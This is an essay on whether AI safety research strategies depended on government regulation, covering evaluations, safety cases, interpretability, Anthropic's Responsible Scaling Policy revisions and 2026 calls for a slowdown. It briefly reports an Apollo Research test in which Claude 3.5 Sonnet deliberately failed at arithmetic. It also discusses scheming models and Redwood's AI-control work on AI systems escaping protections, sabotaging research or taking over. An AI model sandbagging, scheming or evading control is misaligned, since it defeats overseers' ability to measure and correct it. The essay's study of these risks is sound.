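Some researchers tested whether a model would deceive its developers or otherwise act against their intentions. In experiments by Apollo Research, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately failed at arithmetic. One purpose of such tests was to convince people who doubted that the danger was real. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), the AI researcher David Krueger said it was "hard for people to believe that the problem is as bad" as it was. He wanted technical researchers to produce effective demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and explain to policymakers how little anyone understood about the inside of a neural network.

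An experiment meant to win support for a law achieves its purpose only if officials act on it. But the same experiment can also help a lab find out which kind of training caused a behaviour and whether another kind removes it. Richard Ngo told McLean that it was "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", often in ways nobody can predict.

Better understanding can also speed up AI development. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, compared the labs to cars driving through fog towards spikes and a cliff, with piles of gold along the way. She would clear the fog even though the drivers would then speed up to reach the gold, because otherwise they would probably hit the spikes or go over the cliff. Her argument depends on the labs being able to change course. If each lab believes the others will take the rewards, they may all continue despite understanding the danger.

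Alignment work depended partly on government action. A demonstration can help labs fix a particular fault without any law, but if it showed that nobody should build the next model, acting on it would require someone with the power to stop every lab.

### Interpretability as an audit tool

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations take place inside a neural network. McLean listed "auditing AI systems for dangerous properties like deception before they are deployed" among its possible uses. Evan Hubinger thought it was essential, arguing that researchers could rule out deception with confidence only by looking inside the model. If developers change how they train a model and then see no deception, they can't tell whether they have made it honest or only made its dishonesty harder to notice.

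Cotra was more sceptical that interpretability would be ready in time. She thought that tests of a model's outward behaviour, on which researchers had already made progress, might provide up to 85 per cent of what was needed. A breakthrough in interpretability might provide all of it, but she thought there might not be time to wait for one. Six of the people McLean interviewed considered interpretability one of the most promising areas of research, while two argued against it.

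Interpretability depended less on government than the other lines of work did. A lab that finds its model secretly working against its instructions has good reason to fix it, because customers don't want such a model either. The lab can also examine its own model's weights without involving an outside body. An independent auditor would need access, which a lab could refuse, but the lab could still do most of the useful work itself.

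Looking for faults in a model doesn't depend on government action as long as the lab can repair what it finds. A lab that finds a fault it doesn't know how to fix has to decide whether to release the model, like a lab whose safety case has failed, and may release it anyway. A lab might also avoid looking too closely if finding a fault would be expensive. A law requiring audits would help in both situations, though researchers would first have to develop good enough auditing tools.

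### Having AI do alignment research during a delay

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", many copies of which could then work on aligning much more capable systems. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. No law required OpenAI to continue the project.

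Any lab could try to automate alignment research without government action, but some people hoped to combine automation with a delay. Once AI systems were good enough to do useful research, labs would stop making them more capable for a while and use them to work on alignment. Ben Cottier, another of McLean's interviewees, thought gaining time was a useful goal because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies. He expected researchers to find a safe approach eventually if they had enough time to try many.

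A leading lab could manage a short delay alone. Suppose its AI researchers need twelve months to solve the most important problems, and its closest rival is four months behind. The lab can spend the first four months on alignment and still be level with its rival. For the remaining eight, it needs its rivals to wait too, or it must accept that one of them will take the lead. Several labs could voluntarily agree to wait, but each would worry about the others cheating, and labs outside the agreement could keep going.

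Any delay longer than the leading lab's advantage over its competitors depends entirely on government action. Anthropic made a related argument in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason as this kind of collective action problem.

| Line of work | What a lab could still do without a law | Dependence on government |
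|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Protect its models better after a worrying result | Partial |
| Safety cases | Find weaknesses in its own reasoning before a release | Partial, rising with capability |
| Demonstrations of misaligned behaviour | Study a failure and change its training | Partial |
| Interpretability as an audit tool | Find and repair faults in its own models | None, if it can repair them |
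| AI alignment research during a delay | Delay for as long as its lead lasts | Full for a longer delay |

### Anthropic's pessimistic scenario

Anthropic had a plan for the possibility that alignment research would fail altogether. In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, the company wrote that AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this impact might start to arrive within ten years. It added that "we aren't confident it will go well".

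The essay considered three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods would be largely sufficient to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, alignment would take a great deal of scientific and engineering work, but researchers could succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody could control systems much more capable than people, so nobody should build them.

In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe and to raise the alarm. The world's institutions could then work together to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. If the situation was slightly less hopeless, they might halt progress while researchers kept looking for a solution. This plan depends entirely, or almost entirely, on government, because Anthropic could stop its own work but that would do little about the other labs.

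Anthropic's plan also needed institutions to be ready before anyone raised the alarm. Its essay warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so the evidence could appear suddenly. Governments would then have to act within weeks or months. If they had no regulator and no way of checking what other countries were doing, they would probably have to build both during the emergency. The essay explained how Anthropic would look for the evidence better than it explained how anyone would respond to it.

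Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, that the essay did not discuss Anthropic's relations with governments, the effect of its actions on other labs, or the strong incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to move faster. The criticism about incentives is particularly important for the pessimistic scenario, because the company would have to raise the alarm by announcing that its main product should not exist when that product was at its most valuable.

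In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that if Anthropic paused alone to warn the world, it would probably "make us look deluded and over-alarmist" in the political climate of the time. He also expected rival developers to find it easier to raise money and hire people. He thought a pause could be a good idea in other circumstances. But if he was right about 2026, Anthropic could not count on pausing alone to make governments act, and would need them to be listening already.

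### What 17 experts thought would prevent a catastrophe

In McLean's interviews, researchers often included governments in their plans without being asked about government. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean spoke to 17 AI safety experts, including Krueger, Cotra, Hubinger, Ngo, Nora Belrose and Holly Elmore. McLean asked them to imagine a world in which people working on AI safety had prevented AI from causing an existential catastrophe, and to say what those people had done.

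Eight of the experts stressed technical solutions. Five of those eight mentioned thorough safety tests for frontier models, which labs could use voluntarily or governments could use to enforce rules. Four mentioned scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Six experts stressed spreading safety tools and a culture of caution among developers.

Seven experts stressed regulation, and two others said they were not enthusiastic about it. The most common proposal was to make developers test new models for safety before releasing them. Elmore also wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down data centres if an AI system tried to seize power. Three experts, possibly including some of the seven, wanted to slow AI development in some way.

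Seven of the 17 people stressed regulation and five wanted safety tests, but McLean did not report how many mentioned both. Depending on the overlap, between seven and twelve people (41 to 71 per cent) gave an answer in which government action was either necessary or an obvious advantage.

Even these figures are only a rough guide. McLean chose people partly for their seniority and range of views, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, which probably lowered the number who wanted governments to halt AI. The questions changed over time, and McLean warned readers not to treat the interviews as a scientific survey. An expert who didn't mention regulation may still have supported it.

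In his interview, Krueger doubted that passing a law would be enough, because people ignore laws they don't consider legitimate. He gave the example of speed limits, which most drivers expect one another to break a little. He expected the incentives to use AI to be very strong, so he thought governments would also have to change what people considered acceptable.

### The dispute over the 60 per cent

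In February 2026, Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's new policy set off an argument over how much of the field had relied on conditional rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that people worried about AI had faced a choice about three years earlier. Some, including Habryka, wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too quickly and ask them to slow it down. Others preferred if-then commitments, which companies and officials could accept without believing the danger was close.

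Habryka thought most of the field's resources had gone into if-then commitments. Groups such as METR and Apollo would develop tests for the "ifs", and people in companies and governments would write the "thens". When a commenter said this was overstated, Habryka estimated that about 60 per cent of talent and funding had moved to such plans, and called the effort a huge waste of resources.

A commenter pointed out that many people, such as those at Redwood Research, were working directly on understanding or reducing misalignment, and thought that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy Habryka described at least a year earlier. Habryka answered that few organisations outside the labs worked directly on misalignment.

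Barnes defended METR, writing that its broad aim had always been to keep the world from being taken by surprise, though she admitted that she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. Her recollection matches what she told Filan in July 2024. She also doubted that METR had taken many experienced people from other technical work, since only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety.

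Another commenter disagreed and named 14 people at METR, including Barnes, with long connections to the field. Barnes replied that many of them had been students, had worked only part-time or had done non-technical jobs. The two were partly counting different things. METR may have taken few experienced alignment researchers and still have attracted many talented people who would otherwise have worked on some other project to reduce AI risk.

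A supporter of company policies objected that evaluations predated if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at almost every point. Evaluations also had benefits that did not depend on anyone making a commitment. Habryka remembered that company safety policies had seemed central in many conversations with people considering jobs at METR or Apollo. Both could be right, because a person might join METR hoping that its tests would trigger a pause and still do work that was useful without one.

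Habryka's other figures make it hard to accept 60 per cent as a share of people. He thought almost half of the field's talent worked at Anthropic. He first said that most of the safety work there was organised around the company's policy, but after another objection he said he had overstated this and lowered the share to about 15 to 20 per cent. That is at most 10 per cent of the whole field. To reach 60 per cent, practically everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on evaluations and commitments, which was clearly not the case.

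The share of funding could have been higher, but nobody in the discussion gave a breakdown. The 60 per cent figure, even if accurate, would include evaluations that labs could use voluntarily, so not all of that work would be useless without government. Habryka's claims that METR and Apollo were among the most popular places to work, and that many people joined them expecting tests to lead to binding action, were better supported.

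He also argued that politicians had shown more interest in direct measures than in conditional ones. He cited SB 1047, which he said would have made developers liable for harm without depending on evaluations. This was only partly true, since the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases relied on developers' own tests. The supporter of company policies replied that attempts to slow AI had achieved almost nothing, while laws such as California's SB 53 were partly based on company policies. The laws passed so far support that reply, although none of the American ones requires a developer to stop.

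### How the chance of regulation affects the value of research

The likelihood of government action matters when choosing what to work on because it changes the expected risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent without binding rules and 1 per cent with them. If such rules have a 50 per cent chance of passing, the expected risk is 5.5 per cent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10). If their chance falls to 10 per cent, the expected risk rises to 9.1 per cent (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10).

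Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. An improved training method would reduce the risk from 10 to 7 per cent if governments passed no rules, but would make no difference if they did. A better test for regulators would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent if governments passed rules, but nobody would use it without them.

| Project | Expected risk if rules have a 50% chance | Expected risk if rules have a 10% chance |
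|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Improved training method | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Better test for regulators | 5.25% | 9.05% |

When the chance of rules falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the benefit of the training method rises from 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points, while the benefit of the test falls from 0.25 to 0.05 points. A researcher who lost confidence in governments during 2024 would therefore have had good reason to move towards work that labs would use even without rules.

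The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out several things that could change the result. It treats the chance of rules as fixed, but a convincing demonstration of danger might make politicians more likely to act. It also assumes that rules pass either in full or not at all, whereas governments have mostly passed weak ones. Rules might do harm, as Belrose feared, or come too late to help. The 1 per cent figure also depends on regulators having useful tests. If nobody developed those tests because rules looked unlikely, any rules that did pass would achieve much less.

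That last problem is a reason for some people to prepare for laws that probably won't pass soon. Writing a good safety test can take years, and politicians may want one within weeks of a disaster. Barnes made a version of this argument in 2026, writing that political will might be much higher in future and that METR could help direct it into a better-informed response.

### Whether researchers hid their dependence on governments

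Many of the people behind these plans said openly that they relied on governments. In 2023, METR, Christiano and Karnofsky all presented company policies as a step towards regulation. Buhl and colleagues gave regulators a prominent role in their paper on safety cases. When OpenAI announced its automated alignment researcher, it also said that managing the risks of superintelligence would require new institutions.

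Researchers were less clear about how much would be left if governments did nothing. Karnofsky thought industry standards with conditional pauses would still be much better than nothing. But in 2026 he explained that he and others had introduced company policies when prospects for aggressive regulation were "roughly at their peak", and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected far more regulation by 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar admission from Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic: "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

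Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from hackers backed by foreign states. If the company would have stopped on its own, its plan depended much less on government than METR's did.

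The evidence for these conversations comes mainly from Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, but a public exchange from 2023 supports it. After someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the company's commitment to pause. He did not mention in that reply that the company might change the conditions if governments failed to act.

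Hubinger defended himself in 2026, saying he had only been explaining what the policy contained at the time. He said his original article had been "extremely clear" that the plan depended heavily on company policies turning into regulation. He now thought this was extremely unlikely and that people should therefore put less faith in the plan. Mowshowitz appreciated the admission but found Habryka's reading of the 2023 exchange more convincing.

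Both men have a point. *RSPs are pauses done right* did connect company policies to government action, so Hubinger had not hidden the dependence. But someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic in 2023 could reasonably have concluded from Hubinger's reply that the company would pause under the stated conditions whatever governments did. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from his complaint, saying Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him about how far the policy bound the company.

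## January 2025 onward: plans rewritten on the assumption that governments would not act

In January 2025, the month Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement, two researchers at Redwood Research were already planning for a situation where nobody would force AI companies to be careful. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be working against their developers.

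In *Ten people on the inside*, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris (2025) described several situations in which safety researchers might find themselves. The most careful developer he described tries to make a safety case, which he took to mean a less than 1 per cent chance that its AI systems would escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if they tried hard to get round its protections. He thought competition would probably stop companies from holding themselves to this standard. He expected even fairly reasonable developers to be too rushed to install protections carefully. An unreasonable developer would be bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it.

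Shlegeris concentrated on a company of this last kind where ten employees take misalignment seriously and management does not. The ten can gather evidence of danger, add safety measures, or do alignment research. Their measures have to use little computing power, since he imagined them getting perhaps 3 per cent of the company's total. The measures also can't interfere with anyone else's work, because the company will remove any that do.

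This plan requires nothing from a government and very little from the company, but the company may not provide even that. OpenAI, for example, had publicly promised its alignment team a fifth of its computing power and then disbanded the team.

### Why Greenblatt expected no safety cases

Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt explained that month why he thought the careful situation was unlikely. In his view, a company that built AI able to outperform top human experts at practically all intellectual work would ideally show that the company's lifetime risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below about 0.25 per cent. He put the chance of companies managing this at under 20 per cent if such AI arrived within four years.

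One obstacle was security. The company would have to protect its weights from the best hackers of the most capable states, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage that in the time. The other was scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. He thought there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would look very reassuring, and even then he would see about a 3 per cent chance that the model was scheming. The company would need other protections to cut the risk another twelvefold, from 3 to 0.25 per cent.

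On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt thought earlier AI systems could speed up the work enough to add the equivalent of six years of safety research. But five of those years would come from systems that made research ten times faster, and the company would first need good evidence that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

He didn't expect a company to stop if it failed to make its case. A pause would probably have to last many years, which would ruin a frontier lab unless its rivals paused too. He also didn't want a relatively responsible company to stop alone, because it could use its more powerful AI to reduce the danger from others. He thought some companies might pause if their leaders put the risk above 50 per cent, but probably not if they put it at 5 per cent a year. He thought governments were unlikely to step in quickly enough, though clear evidence of misalignment might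 change that.

Greenblatt therefore became less interested in tests that would help only as part of a safety case. He feared that if such a test showed danger, it "wouldn't actually change anyone's actions". He preferred tests that could convince outsiders of a danger or help a company choose between safety methods. He accepted that someone much more optimistic about regulation might disagree.

In October 2025 he sorted plans by how much political will they required:

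- Plan A: governments make a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow development down.
- Plan B: the US government helps American companies gain time to work on safety.
- Plan C: the leading company spends its own lead on safety, with little help from government.
- Plan D: the company doesn't take misalignment seriously, and a small group inside does what it can.

Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. In 2026 he raised the Plan A estimate to about 19 per cent. One person's guess that nearly triples in a year is weak evidence, but in both versions political will removed more than half of the risk. Greenblatt could therefore believe that government action mattered enormously and still advise people to prepare for hurried or careless companies, because he expected companies to behave that way.

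### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own promises. It had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. In 2023 it could imagine loosening this promise only in an extreme emergency. GovAI points out that the second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The wider exception was close to the one METR had originally suggested.

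Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depended on what every developer did, and that if one stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Researchers had used the same reasoning in 2023 to argue for a law, and Anthropic was now using it to explain what a company should do without one.

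| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if protections fall behind, with an exception for dangerous rivals | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection required for more capable models | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Show that risks are acceptable once a model can replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, with a strong safety argument recommended for the industry |
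| Chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 protections in place | Level 3 protections kept |
| Public account of risk | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic divided its old promises into those it would keep regardless of what its rivals did and those it thought the whole industry should adopt. The industry recommendations are demanding. For example, the developer of an AI system that could automate research should make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry them out was probably to have third parties judge whether each developer's argument was good enough, perhaps under national regulation. The part of the policy that might keep the risk low therefore still depended on a regulator.

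Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it would grade itself. One goal was to keep and analyse records of all its important AI development, so that it could spot sabotage by employees or by the AI. The company said these goals were not "hard commitments".

Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports covering its public models and the riskier ones it used internally. It would acknowledge a serious risk in these reports even if its own contribution to that risk was small compared with that of rivals' models. If it justified going ahead largely by citing those rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. Anthropic would also have to describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It had to obtain an outside review only if a report covered an extremely capable model and left out important information.

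To see how the promises changed, suppose Anthropic trains a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and can't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. The earlier policy would have required the company to wait for better security unless it used the exception. Under version 3.0, its duty depends on its rivals:

- If no rival will soon have such a model, Anthropic must wait until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead.
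- If every rival with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic must wait until its own are at least as good.
- If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasons in a Risk Report.

Anthropic has the least reason to stop by itself when a careless rival is close behind, and that is also when the public would benefit most from a rule that bound both companies.

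### What Karnofsky thought he had got wrong

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote that he originally wanted company safety policies to push companies to work harder on protections, try out practices that regulators might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He said a long voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

In hindsight, he thought METR's exception for reckless rivals was based on overestimating how clearly tests would show whether a model was dangerous and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. He had imagined a moment when the danger would be clear enough to support a campaign for global action, but companies could still avoid causing it. He now thought it was a mistake to expect a single moment like that.

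The old policy's next stages also looked impossible to Karnofsky. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would require protection against hackers working for states within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it that fast without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar, and he didn't think Anthropic should do either alone. The promise also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, since admitting that it had could stop the company's work.

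Karnofsky was "sad and disappointed" by how little interest there was in regulation he would consider sufficient to keep risks low. He had hoped that company policies would help build a consensus for it. But he denied that version 3 of the policy was a response to a recent loss of hope in governments, which he called old news, and said his main reason for the revision was to correct flaws in the policy's design. He had begun pushing for it in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

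His hopes for legislation became more modest. In 2023 he thought governments might be more likely to create an ambitious safety regime if companies agreed that one was desirable. By 2026 he put more emphasis on companies adopting precautions that didn't slow them down, which the law could then gradually require. This realistically describes how the American state laws developed. But this approach offers much less to anyone who thinks development itself must slow down, because no company can demonstrate that precaution without putting itself at a disadvantage.

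### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. The LessWrong user aysja wrote that many people had understood the promise to pause as the main reason for the policy, and that some had made career decisions because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to wait until protections were in place. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

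Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, said Anthropic and its staff had presented the commitments as firmer than they were in order to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He said Anthropic and its staff had also used the commitments to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to impose strict ones. If that is true, the policy may have helped produce the weak regulation that Anthropic later gave as a reason for changing it.

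Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. Thomas said that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3 did. Thomas called this poor judgement and accepted a share of the blame, but disputed the claim about regulation, saying Anthropic had meant its promises to make similar laws more likely by showing that the promises worked. Thomas thought the laws had not followed partly because politics changed, partly because other companies did too little, and partly because nobody could choose sensible thresholds years in advance.

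Karnofsky replied that he had never agreed that only the details would change. Other large projects he had worked on became almost unrecognisable, and he expected the same of a new way of managing risk. He said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had relied on it. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked, saying that this revision had taken a year of hard work.

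The critics had the better argument about the promise. The board could always change the policy, but calling something a commitment invites people to rely on it, and Thomas's admission shows that Anthropic's staff encouraged them to. A promise isn't binding just because the procedure for changing it is difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by April 2026, Habryka's prediction market on whether the commitments would force Anthropic to pause had fallen to about zero.

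Fewer people disputed the decision itself. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considered unworkable, though he wanted people to hold it responsible for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also preferred an open change to a quiet violation later, but thought the broken promise would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. That trust matters because an international agreement on AI would depend partly on what companies say about their own models.

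Two researchers at GovAI considered what else Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the promise and either paused and fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk. They preferred the open change, although their first reaction had been negative, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also argued that if, as Anthropic argued, no developer could stop alone without falling behind, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for strong regulation. One commenter similarly wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating political will as something that companies could not influence.

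Hubinger wrote that the theory of change for these policies "heavily depends on them translating into regulation". He said he no longer expected that, so version 3 relied on transparency instead. Under that plan, the public learns how dangerous a company thinks its models are, and someone then has to decide how to respond. Chris Painter of METR liked the more open reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger would grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

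Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed about how much of the field had relied on if-then commitments, and they also drew different lessons from the weak political response. Karnofsky, who had built a plan around growing political support, was disappointed. He thought the response counted against campaigns for an immediate pause even more than against company policies, since he had seen almost no appetite for limits on training. Habryka answered that he had never expected much support for slowing AI, and that it was about where he had expected it to be in 2023, or slightly higher.

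### Transparency, work inside labs and calls for a halt

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), an essay by someone who had worked on METR's original proposal, recounts the plan as the writer understood it in 2024. Conditional commitments would gain time, AI systems would meanwhile do useful research, and people would turn the results into technical and political solutions. The plan assumed that governments would not halt AI immediately but might support pauses once the situation became truly dangerous. A commenter objected that this was one circle's plan, not the whole field's.

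Researchers responded in different ways once government action looked doubtful. METR focused on telling the public how capable and risky AI systems were. Many others went to work inside a lab, and *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Others asked governments for more than before. Barnett and Scher, who had proposed the "Off Switch", preferred a halt to every other strategy they considered, according to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group called it a recommendation, not a prediction.

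Shlegeris also said he had once thought that solving misalignment would require some brilliant new insight. He now thought that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably deal with much of it, but he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies would have the time or appetite to carry out. His view helps explain why some technical researchers moved into advocacy. If companies won't use existing methods, persuading someone to require them may achieve more than inventing another.

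### Whether September 2026 revived the old hope

The companies began asking for outside restraint in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for global coordination, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI soon followed with a memo in which Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Altman had suggested something similar in May 2023. By mid-July, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written in favour of regulating frontier AI (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

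Their employees went further in public than most had in 2023. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories wanted Washington's help with a plan for slowing AI. They said competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow all frontier AI development. They asked for the ability to gain time later, much as Muehlhauser had in April 2023.

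Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but a company that slowed down alone would lose. Karnofsky had rejected that description in February because he believed some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause. If he was right, an agreement among the willing companies would fail, and only a government could make the others comply.

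In September the warnings became blunter. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Hubinger supported Jacob Coxon, the colleague who had resigned from Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

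These statements show that researchers inside the labs felt a greater need for government action, but they are weak evidence that anyone expected it. In the remarks Axios quoted, neither Pachocki nor Hubinger predicted that governments would act, and Hubinger had called the necessary regulation extremely unlikely seven months earlier.

Mowshowitz came closer to reviving the old expectation that governments would act. That week Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* on 10 September that it was suddenly "not so crazy to think such a thing might pass", a weaker claim than saying it was likely to pass. He thought people were at last saying openly that AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation had prompted many more of them to do so.

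There were good reasons for caution. On the day Coxon announced his departure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of asking for one thing in public and paying lobbyists to seek the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. By the end of the month, the Senate talks had stalled and the companies had signed a voluntary accord. The stronger bills came in December, and Congress has not voted on them.

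The September alarm gave Anthropic a chance to use its recommendations for the industry. Karnofsky had wanted the company to be able to tell governments to enforce them "if there were a surge in political will". He had in mind a system like drug approval, in which developers would have to make the case that their risks were low. But Anthropic's October draft bill placed the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic was asking for much less than it recommended in its own policy, perhaps because it believed that Congress would accept nothing stronger.
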